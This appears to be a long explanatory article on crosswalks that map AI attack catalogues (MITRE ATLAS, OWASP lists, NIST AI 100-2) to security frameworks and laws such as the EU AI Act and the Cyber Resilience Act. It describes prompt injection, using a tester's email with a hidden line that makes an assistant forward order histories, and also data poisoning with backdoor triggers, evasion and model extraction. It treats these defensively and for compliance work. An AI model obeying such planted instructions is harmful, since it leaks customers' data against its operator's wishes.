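# Mapping AI attack catalogues to compliance obligations

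## Attack catalogues, control frameworks and laws: what a crosswalk connects

A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one document to related entries in another. In AI security, crosswalks link attack catalogues, which are structured lists of ways to attack AI systems, to the safeguards that organisations adopt and the laws that bind them. Security engineers, auditors and lawyers work from different documents, and a crosswalk helps them trace a finding from one to another.

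Suppose a company's customer-service assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text. A tester sends the company an email with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward a customer's order history to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The tester reports this as a prompt injection and gives its codes from two attack catalogues, AML.T0051 and LLM01. The report goes to a compliance officer, who keeps a register of obligations (things the law requires of a named party, with a penalty for failure) and controls (technical or organisational safeguards that the company puts in place and an auditor can check). The register has no entry for prompt injection, and the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not contain the phrase. The officer still has to say which obligation the finding relates to, if any, and whether the engineers' fix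 will count as evidence at the next audit.

A crosswalk gives the officer a row to start from, but that row may be wrong. A company can also fill in the whole table without stopping its assistant from forwarding order histories. It is therefore unclear whether crosswalks make systems safer or only make compliance easier to show.

A crosswalk connects documents that people consult for different reasons. Engineers use attack catalogues to learn what can go wrong, security managers use control frameworks (organised sets of controls or outcomes) to decide what to put in place, and lawyers use statutes to learn who must do what. Few of these documents are legally binding.

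| Document | Author | What it lists | Entries | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government | Attack techniques, under the attacker's aims | 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (May 2026) | No |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation | Risks | 10 (August 2026 edition) | No |
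| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Risks | 10 | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NIST, the US standards agency | Classes of attack, with mitigations | 4 main classes, with a detailed index | No |
| NIST SP 800-53 | NIST | Controls | 20 families, more than 1,000 controls and enhancements | US federal agencies |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Outcomes | 4 functions, 72 subcategories | No |
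| Generative AI Profile | NIST | Risks and suggested actions | 12 risks, just over 200 actions | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, international standards bodies | Management requirements and controls | 38 controls in its annex | No, though a contract may demand it |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Obligations | 113 articles as adopted in 2024 | Yes |

### The attack catalogues

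ATLAS describes attacks from the attacker's point of view, in a matrix of tactics and techniques. A tactic is the reason for an action, and a technique is the way the attacker carries it out. In the online guide *MITRE ATLAS*, for example, the technique Discover AI Model Family belongs to the tactic Discovery. Some techniques have sub-techniques. MITRE also provides mitigations, which are measures against particular techniques, and case studies of attacks and research exercises.

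Most of the tactics, such as Initial Access and Exfiltration, would be familiar to anyone who defends an ordinary network, but AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are specific to AI. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by a security training company, explains that AI Model Access covers how much of the model an attacker can reach, from sending queries over a public interface to holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). AI Attack Staging covers preparation needed only for attacks on machine learning, such as building a stand-in model to rehearse on.

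ATLAS has grown quickly. It launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). The September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). CyberDefenders counts roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques, an increase of about half in eight months. Much of the increase came from industry. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit a project in which sixteen companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now issues a release every month.

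A crosswalk's coverage score, the share of entries with at least one link, depends on which entries are counted. EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations, while CyberDefenders counts 101 techniques. Both can be right, since one figure includes sub-techniques. But a crosswalk with links for 80 entries would score 79% on the smaller count and 47% on the larger. Readers can't interpret a score properly unless its author names the release and the unit.

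The entries also rest on unequal evidence. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded the maturity of each technique, and the lowest grade, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A compliance team that gives every row of the matrix equal weight therefore treats techniques shown only in research the same as those criminals use.

The OWASP lists are much shorter and serve a different purpose. The OWASP GenAI Security Project writes them, and OWASP (2026) describes the project as an open-source community of more than 30,000 members. Each entry in the Top 10 for LLM Applications explains one risk in plain language and gives attack scenarios and mitigations. The 2025 edition listed prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, vector and embedding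 weaknesses, misinformation and unbounded consumption. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* records that the August 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered them and renamed one.

Several of these risks are design weaknesses rather than attacks. Excessive agency, for example, means that developers have given an application more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. An attacker can exploit this weakness, but it exists even without an attack. So when a mapper links an ATLAS technique to an OWASP risk, the link often connects an attacker's action to a design weakness.

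The 2026 ranking mostly reflects expert opinion about danger, not how often attacks occur. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, reports that 6,639 recorded incidents determined a quarter of the ranking and practitioner consensus determined the rest. Prompt injection came first for the third edition running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded incidents are fairly few. The experts' judgement may still be sound, since organisations may fail to notice or report these attacks.

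OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. It covers agents, which are systems that use a model to plan and carry out actions with software tools. Its risks, coded ASI01 to ASI10, include goal hijacking and rogue agents. The 2026 LLM list contains a small crosswalk, with links to this agentic list, ATLAS, NIST documents and CWE, MITRE's list of software weakness types (OWASP, 2026).

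Neither list is meant to be complete. *AI Security Overview*, from OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project with a guide of more than 300 pages, describes the LLM list as an intentionally incomplete tool for quick awareness. A company that has linked all ten entries to controls has therefore covered ten well-chosen topics, but not every threat.

NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is the most academic of the catalogues. NIST first published these voluntary guidelines in January 2024 and finalised a revised edition in 2025. They separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. NIST lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive systems. For generative systems it adds misuse, in which someone uses a model for harmful ends. An index lets anyone building a crosswalk cite a particular attack precisely.

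*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, 2026), a public draft of 9 November, will succeed the 2025 edition under a new number, SP 2400-102. Comments are open until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. The draft also uses "SI systems" where the 2025 edition has "AI systems". NIST explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence". Searches that use the old term or document number will need to be adjusted.

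### Four attacks

A prompt injection plants instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model acts against its operator's wishes. It works because the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents all reach the model as one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. An attacker may type the instruction directly or hide it in a web page, a file or, as in the tester's case, an email. OWASP puts both versions under one entry, while the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 separates them into direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection attacks.

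In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in a model's training data so that the model makes the mistakes the attacker wants. Some poisoning just degrades the model. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, and ordinary tests of the finished product may never include that trigger. The AI Exchange treats poisoning as a development-time threat, so the useful evidence for compliance is in records of where the training data came from, which a supplier may hold.

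Evasion happens once the model is in use. The attacker changes an input so that the model misjudges it, for example by passing a malicious file as harmless or failing to recognise a person on camera. The change can also be physical. An ATLAS entry reproduced by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, mentions stickers and T-shirts with adversarial patterns, and laser pointers aimed at sensors. Attackers who cannot inspect the target often train a proxy model, search for inputs that fool it, and try those inputs on the real system. This works often enough to be useful because models with similar training tend to share errors.

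Model extraction copies a model through its normal interface. The attacker sends many queries, records the answers and trains a new model on them. The copy saves the attacker much of the cost of development and can also serve as the proxy for an evasion attack.

The catalogues classify model extraction differently. The NIST taxonomy treats it as a privacy attack, while ATLAS puts it under Exfiltration, the tactic of getting data out. OWASP dropped its separate entry for model theft in the 2025 edition and covers the attack under unbounded consumption, a risk that mainly concerns applications that let users run up excessive queries and costs. Someone mapping by headings alone could link the same attack to privacy controls, data-loss controls or usage limits, depending on the catalogue, although all three are somewhat relevant.

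### The control frameworks

SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, written long before language models were in wide use. Federal rules require US agencies to apply it, and many private organisations adopt it by choice or because a government contract requires it. Its entries are specific. For example, control AC-6, least privilege, limits users and processes to the access their tasks require, which an auditor can check against a system's settings. This control also bears on the tester's finding, because an assistant without permission to send mail to outside addresses could not have forwarded the order history, regardless of the hidden line's instructions.

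The AI Risk Management Framework is looser in form. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, it was released on 26 January 2023, is voluntary and is being revised. The audit firm I.S. Partners summarises its four functions: Govern sets up oversight and policies, Map establishes the context and the people a system affects, Measure evaluates performance and risk, and Manage addresses risks in order of priority. The functions contain 72 subcategories, which describe outcomes but leave the method open. Under Measure 2.7, an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system.

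That subcategory shows how granularity, or how finely a document divides its subject, can make mapping difficult. Nearly every technique in ATLAS relates to security and resilience, so a mapper could correctly link all of them to Measure 2.7, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from those links about what to build.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, released in July 2024, brings the AI Risk Management Framework somewhat closer to the attack catalogues. It names twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including information security, and suggests actions for the framework's subcategories. NIST is also preparing a profile for critical infrastructure and published a concept note for it in April 2026.

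ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, deals with the organisation more than with any one system. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and a routine for correcting faults. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation decides which of them apply and justifies the ones it leaves out. Unlike the NIST framework, it allows for certification by an outside auditor, which appeals to companies whose customers want proof. The certificate confirms that the company runs a process for managing AI risk. It does not show how any system performed in tests, so the assistant in the example could belong to a certified company.

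### The law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places obligations on organisations that develop, sell or use AI systems in the EU and enforces them with fines. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

Legal obligations always apply to someone, but attack catalogues don't specify who is responsible for the part of the system that failed. Anyone who links a technique to an article of law has to add that information. The AI Exchange explains how responsibility depends on how a company obtains its model. If a supplier hosts the model, the company is still responsible for its own application, prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and monitoring. If the company runs an outside model on its own machines, it is also responsible for patching, isolation and the integrity of the model file. If it trains or adapts a model, it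 is responsible for the training data as well. Many products mix these arrangements, and the Exchange advises recording responsibility for each component separately.

The same crosswalk row could be right for one company and wrong for another that suffered the same prompt injection.

### Where security crosswalks came from

Compliance teams were linking security standards to one another well before AI became a concern, mostly to avoid preparing the same evidence twice. Today's AI crosswalks descend directly from a mapping between MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of techniques used against conventional computer systems, based on observed intrusions. In December 2020, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group funded by member companies, published thousands of links between ATT&CK techniques and SP 800-53 controls. A security team could then look up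 which techniques an existing control might hinder, or look for controls against a given technique.

ATLAS made the idea easy to carry over to AI because MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK. Fourteen of ATLAS's sixteen original tactics came directly from ATT&CK. The two catalogues have since become less distinct. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for the October release of ATT&CK list new techniques that focus on or use AI, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure.

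NIST's AI crosswalks began as governance work. When NIST released its AI framework in January 2023, it also published a table that compared the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI with an OECD recommendation, two US policy documents and the EU AI Act, then a proposal. Later tables linked the framework to ISO/IEC 42001 and to guidance from Singapore and Japan. These tables compare principles and processes and contain no attacks. An AI security crosswalk from ATLAS to the EU AI Act combines the security and governance traditions, so it has to link precise descriptions of attackers' actions to broadly stated duties.

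Advocates claim three benefits for crosswalks, none of which is a measured fall in successful attacks. The most concrete is less duplicated work. I.S. Partners argues that the functions of the NIST framework align closely with compliance schemes that companies already follow, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, so companies can add AI to an existing programme. The firm has a commercial interest in that view, but its reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since an access review that satisfies three frameworks only has to be done once. The saving grows with the number of documents. Linking each of the nine documents in the table above to every other would take 36 crosswalks, while linking each to a common hub takes nine. OWASP's OpenCRE project uses such a hub, linking various standards to a shared catalogue of requirements.

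Another claim is that crosswalks give people a shared vocabulary. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that without one, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This is based on the firm's experience with clients, and it concerns using ATLAS for threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) rather than using compliance tables. It does suggest that common names help engineers talk to one another. Whether they also help compliance officers depends on how well the crosswalk's links preserve the names' meaning.

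Finally, a crosswalk should make gaps visible, since an attack with no matching control leaves an empty cell. The AI Exchange criticises standards as fragmented, inconsistent and incomplete, and its roadmap combines closing the gaps with mapping to NIST and ATLAS in one workstream. A cell may be empty because no safeguard is known, because the framework covers the attack in words too general for the mapper to have recognised, or because the technique entered the catalogue after the mapper finished. With ATLAS on a monthly schedule, new techniques can appear within weeks of a mapping's completion.

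## What the law requires on AI security, and when a mapping has legal effect

The EU AI Act places most of its security duties in four articles. Articles 9, 15 and 73 bind providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Article 55 binds providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that only uses a system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions. Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2 with the latest changes marked.

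The same attack can also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products, so the table includes that law's reporting duty.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Manage risks throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
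| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | In practice, the same dates as Articles 9 and 15 |
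| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |

### The duties in detail

Article 9 requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must estimate those risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, test the system, and repeat the work as data arrives from systems in use. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. The article names no attacks, and an attack is relevant to it only if it could harm people. Model theft can therefore fall outside Article 9 when the only harm is the developer's financial loss, even though ATLAS, OWASP and NIST all list it.

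Article 15 is much closer to the catalogues. Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems work or what they produce. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. Poisoning and evasion match catalogue entries almost word for word. The paragraph does not name prompt injection, so linking the two takes a legal argument. "Model flaws" has no obvious counterpart in a list of attacker techniques, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone attacks it.

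Article 55 concerns general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and are built into other companies' products. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce EU-wide risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory unit for AI. The provider must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty mainly concerns theft of the model or tampering with it, and does not oblige the provider to secure every application that others build on the model against attack.

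Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, ten if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. A harmful malfunction must be reported even if no attacker was involved, but a poisoned model that has harmed nobody need not be. Crosswalks that link attack techniques to Article 73 therefore need another column for consequences.

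### Systems, models and the words "where appropriate"

The Act distinguishes an AI system from an AI model, which is one component of a system, alongside others such as an interface and data processing. Articles 9, 15 and 73 apply to systems and Article 55 applies to models, but a lawyer cannot tell from an ATLAS technique code which one is at issue.

Suppose an attacker plants poisoned text on websites, an AI developer trains a general-purpose model on it, and a software firm builds a recruitment tool on that model. The software firm owes the Article 15 duty, although it never saw the training data. The developer owes the Article 55 duties only if its model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) partly fills this gap. It requires the supplier of a model to agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs to comply. Since July 2026 the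 Act has listed breaches of Article 25(4) among those that can lead to a fine. A crosswalk that links data poisoning only to Article 15 omits the provision the software firm would use to get the evidence.

Whether Article 15 applies depends on a system's use as well as its architecture. Annex III lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including biometrics, education, recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Customer service is not listed, so the company whose assistant forwarded order histories has no Article 15 duty for that assistant, although data-protection law may well apply. If the company used the same model to rank job applicants, an identical injection would involve a high-risk system.

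Even where Article 15 plainly applies, its wording does not settle exactly what a provider must do. Providers must take measures against the listed attacks "where appropriate", and their solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. These duties depend on the particular system and its setting, whereas a catalogue describes attacks in general. Adversarial stickers, for example, matter to a camera that identifies travellers but not to software that scores typed application forms. Even for the camera, the Act sets no success rate that the defence must reach.

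Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", but NIST's taxonomy includes misuse, and someone who misuses a model may hold a valid account. It is arguable whether an account holder who manipulates the system is an unauthorised third party, so a row that links misuse to Article 15 depends on a legal interpretation.

The provider first decides what is appropriate and records its reasons in the technical documentation. For most Annex III systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, so nobody outside the company has to read those reasons before the product goes on sale. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can later demand the documentation and disagree with it. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

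### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 9 and 15, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. The articles now take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which are AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Legislators gave delays with standards and national authorities as their reasons. Article 73 is outside the postponed sections, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk now start on the later dates too.

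Many systems will remain exempt for longer because, under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the rules start comes under them only if its design changes significantly. Under Recital 39, a provider that lawfully sells a single unit of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting Article 15, as long as the design stays the same. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

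A grace period that rewards an unchanged design is an odd incentive for security, because designs often have to change as attackers learn. Its effect will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new defence against an attack as a significant change. A crosswalk user needs to know when a system's first unit went on sale before treating a row as a current duty.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's security articles do not apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Although the text of Article 15 did not change, mapping rows that link attacks on factory robots to it went out of date in July 2026.

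### Harmonised standards

A technical document gains legal effect mainly through Article 40, which covers harmonised standards. These are European standards that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission cites in the Official Journal. A system that meets one has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that doubts the system would then have to show why, whereas without the presumption the provider has to show that its own measures were good enough. Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications with a similar effect if suitable standards are missing.

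A published standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only once the Official Journal cites it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the standard against the Act and cites it only if it accurately reflects the legal provisions. EN 18286, a standard on quality management under Article 17, was published in July 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies behind the standard, calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, but it is not one in the sense of Article 40 until it is cited. Marking the Article 17 rows of a mapping "presumption of conformity" before then is premature.

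For Article 15(5), the relevant text is the draft prEN 18282. According to the cover of its May version, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the document is not a European Standard and may change without notice. The entry for the draft from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July as the end of public comment in Germany, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the draft as under development. The companion draft for Article 9, prEN 18228, is further behind, with German comments closing on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

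prEN 18282 closely follows the structure of Article 15(5), with a clause for each of its five items. Each clause has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. Other clauses cover testing, including red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. An annex relates the standard to the Act's requirements. In effect, the draft is a crosswalk from Article 15(5) to measures and tests. If the standard were cited in the Official Journal, its links would have the legal force that private crosswalks lack.

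The draft's definitions also settle some points on which the catalogues differ. The draft classes model extraction, which each catalogue files under a different heading, as a confidentiality attack, along with system prompt extraction. It defines data poisoning to include tampering with material that a model retrieves while in use, whereas Article 15(5) refers only to the training data set. A mapper working from the statute alone would probably leave out poisoned retrieval data.

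A provider that met the standard would still have to rely heavily on its own judgement. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation, and the introduction disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks. Ordinary IT security is outside the scope. If an intruder altered a model after stealing an administrator's password, much of the relevant protection would fall under other standards, and the presumption would not cover it. Another concern is that the draft has only about one page of measures for threats specific to generative AI, compared with about eleven for the five items that Article 15(5) names.

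CEN and CENELEC may publish the standard without correcting such weaknesses. In October 2025 they adopted a temporary shortcut for AI standards, which lets a draft skip the final formal vote if it passes the enquiry, where national members comment and vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. The shortcut addresses a real problem, since late standards were a main reason for postponing the Act. But even if someone noticed that prEN 18282 omitted an attack, the first edition could still be published without it, and a company following that edition could gain a presumption of conformity if the Commission cited it.

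These technical committees will largely decide what "appropriate" means in practice, so their openness is a legal concern. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the committees more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

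Article 42 adds a route through certification. If a high-risk system holds a certificate under a European cybersecurity scheme created under the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and the Official Journal has cited that scheme, authorities presume that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 as far as the certificate covers them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate falls outside these schemes and gives no such presumption, and neither does national guidance, including the guide to Article 15 from Spain's AI supervision agency.

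The Omnibus added a third paragraph to Article 42 for systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. If such a system meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act, the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Those conditions include the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements for products and for handling vulnerabilities, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A manufacturer that ignored poisoning and evasion could hardly demonstrate this, so manufacturers avoid a second procedure but still need to analyse attacks specific to AI. The accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15 remain separate.

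The route is also narrow. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software placed on the market, and excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own rules. Software offered purely as an online service is mostly outside it. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the Annex III date, and the standards for it are recent. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, put 17 drafts into its approval process in August 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first publication to 18 November.

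Its reporting duty is already in force and differs from the one in Article 73. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, even if nobody has been harmed. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The tester's email to the customer-service assistant would not trigger this duty, because the tester had permission. It could apply if a criminal used the same weakness in a product the Act covers. A crosswalk with a single row for "incident reporting" would merge duties with different triggers, deadlines and recipients.

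Other parts of the Omnibus also contain mappings, which have legal effect because legislators gave them that effect and set its limits. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit some AI Act requirements, including those of Article 15, where product law already provides equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers, and it may not lower the overall level of protection. A change to the Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers rely for the time being on standards cited under the AI Act. Article 27(4) lets a deployer assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights refer to matching sections of a data-protection assessment it has already made.

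### Why a framework match is not legal conformity

Vendors' and consultants' crosswalks have no such backing. Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that they often mislead by implying that ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the AI Act are largely interchangeable once their clauses are aligned. Dhiman identifies three structural differences that aligning clauses cannot remove.

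The most consequential difference is legal status, since the AI Act is binding whereas the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary. Dhiman calls it a "category error with liability consequences" to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of compliance with the Act. This view has some support, because the European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 for the Act's quality management duty even though ISO/IEC 42001 had existed since 2023.

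The documents also differ in scope. The Act regulates individual systems and the parties responsible for them, the NIST framework organises activities across a system's life, and the ISO standard covers an organisation's processes. An auditor might confirm that a company has a sound policy for checking training data without establishing whether it checked the data for its recruitment tool, which is what Article 10 of the Act covers. A company may therefore have to document one control twice, as an organisational policy and as a record for a particular system.

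The remaining difference Dhiman identifies is in how each document treats risk. The Act assigns a system to a category in advance, according to its intended purpose. The NIST framework calls for measuring risk in context, and the ISO standard calls for continually reducing it. A credit-scoring tool can therefore be high-risk in law even when careful measurement finds little remaining risk. Dhiman recommends recording the results separately instead of averaging them, so that a favourable internal score never overrides a legal duty.

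The legal texts largely support Dhiman's argument about status, but Dhiman overstates one point in writing that only harmonised standards under Article 40 will confer a presumption of conformity. Common specifications and European cybersecurity certificates can also do so, and the final Omnibus text added a route through the Cyber Resilience Act. The contrast over risk is also less sharp than Dhiman suggests, and it is much weaker once a system has been classified. An Annex III system can escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, and Article 9 requires providers of those that remain in the category to estimate risks in context.

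Dhiman worked from documents and did not measure how often companies make these mistakes. The paper's own crosswalk also shows how hard the mistakes are to avoid. One row links Article 15 to three NIST characteristics of trustworthy AI and to the ISO standard's "lifecycle and security controls". The table is useful as an index, and Dhiman's plan for a single set of controls and evidence could save real work. But the row would not help an engineer or a regulator decide whether a defence against evasion was appropriate.

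A private crosswalk has a modest legal use. If a provider has not applied standards cited in the Official Journal, its technical documentation must describe how it met the requirements and list the other standards and specifications it used. A good crosswalk can organise that description by linking each requirement to a test result or design decision. The authority weighs this evidence without presuming that the provider complies. Codes of practice for general-purpose models carry somewhat more legal weight. Recital 41 of the Omnibus confirms that they give no presumption of conformity, but providers may rely on codes that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have assessed as adequate.

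### US states that reward following a framework

Some US states give companies a legal benefit for following a named framework, which the AI Act does not do for any NIST document. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is an early example. After a breach of personal information, a company has a defence against tort claims (private lawsuits for harm) alleging inadequate security if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a framework listed in the statute, such as SP 800-53. When NIST revises a listed framework, the company has one year to conform to the revision. A mapping from attacks to SP 800-53 controls could become part of an Ohio company's defence, although the defence would rest on the programme, not the mapping.

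The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework. Another is adversarial testing, for which the statute does not require following a framework.

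Summaries that present the Texas law as a general safe harbour for users of NIST frameworks therefore overstate it. The defence does not protect a company that suffers a prompt injection, because failing to prevent one is not among the banned uses. A company can use the defence if it finds a problem through testing as well as if it follows a framework, which is a healthier incentive than a defence based on paperwork alone. A different Texas statute, in force since September 2025, covers security breaches. It protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, if they maintain a security programme based on a recognised framework. The victim can still recover compensation.

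A mapping's legal effect may not last. Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a defence to companies that found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. The state repealed and replaced the Act in 2026, as Dhiman records. Crosswalks that cite the old defence now cite a repealed provision, and the replacement may not include it.

Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, objects to the whole approach because NIST did not write its frameworks as a standard of care, the level of caution that negligence law expects. The AI Risk Management Framework supports his objection, since it does not define how much security is enough. A company could do what Measure 2.7, the subcategory on security and resilience, describes by evaluating its assistant and documenting that a hidden line in an email makes it forward order histories.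 The Manage function then calls for a response to the risk, but the company may respond by accepting it.

The objection is weaker against SP 800-53, because an expert witness can check a definite control such as least privilege. Even there, organisations choose which controls apply and fill in many of the details themselves. Negligence law allows for some looseness, since courts have long treated industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that few in their trade carried.

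Ohio's legislators seem to have anticipated the problem. They described their law as an incentive and expressly declined to create a minimum security standard. On that reading, a company that ignores NIST is not negligent for that reason alone, and one that follows NIST is rewarded with a defence. Victims may therefore lose a claim against a company whose programme conformed to the framework but whose security was poor. NIST sets no threshold for conformity, so judges must decide what "reasonably conforms" and "substantially complies" require. A judge who takes those words seriously will want to know what the company did about each risk, which a table of matching subcategories does not record.

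## What a single mapping can prove, with one attack traced from catalogue to law

A mapping table can record how and why each pair of entries relates, as well as which entries match. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), usually called NIST IR 8477, describes NIST's method for doing this. It applies to anyone who submits a mapping to NIST's online collection of references, and other mappers can adopt it too.

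The method responds to a fault in many existing tables, which link entries without labelling how they are related. Suppose a table links one standard's control on identity governance to AC-2, the SP 800-53 control on account management. The two controls might be equivalent, one might be a component or a prerequisite of the other, or they might only overlap. Without a label, the row shows only that somebody thought the controls were related, so users still have to read both documents. Scarfone and colleagues say such tables save people "a little time" by pointing them to text that may be relevant.

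### How to document a link

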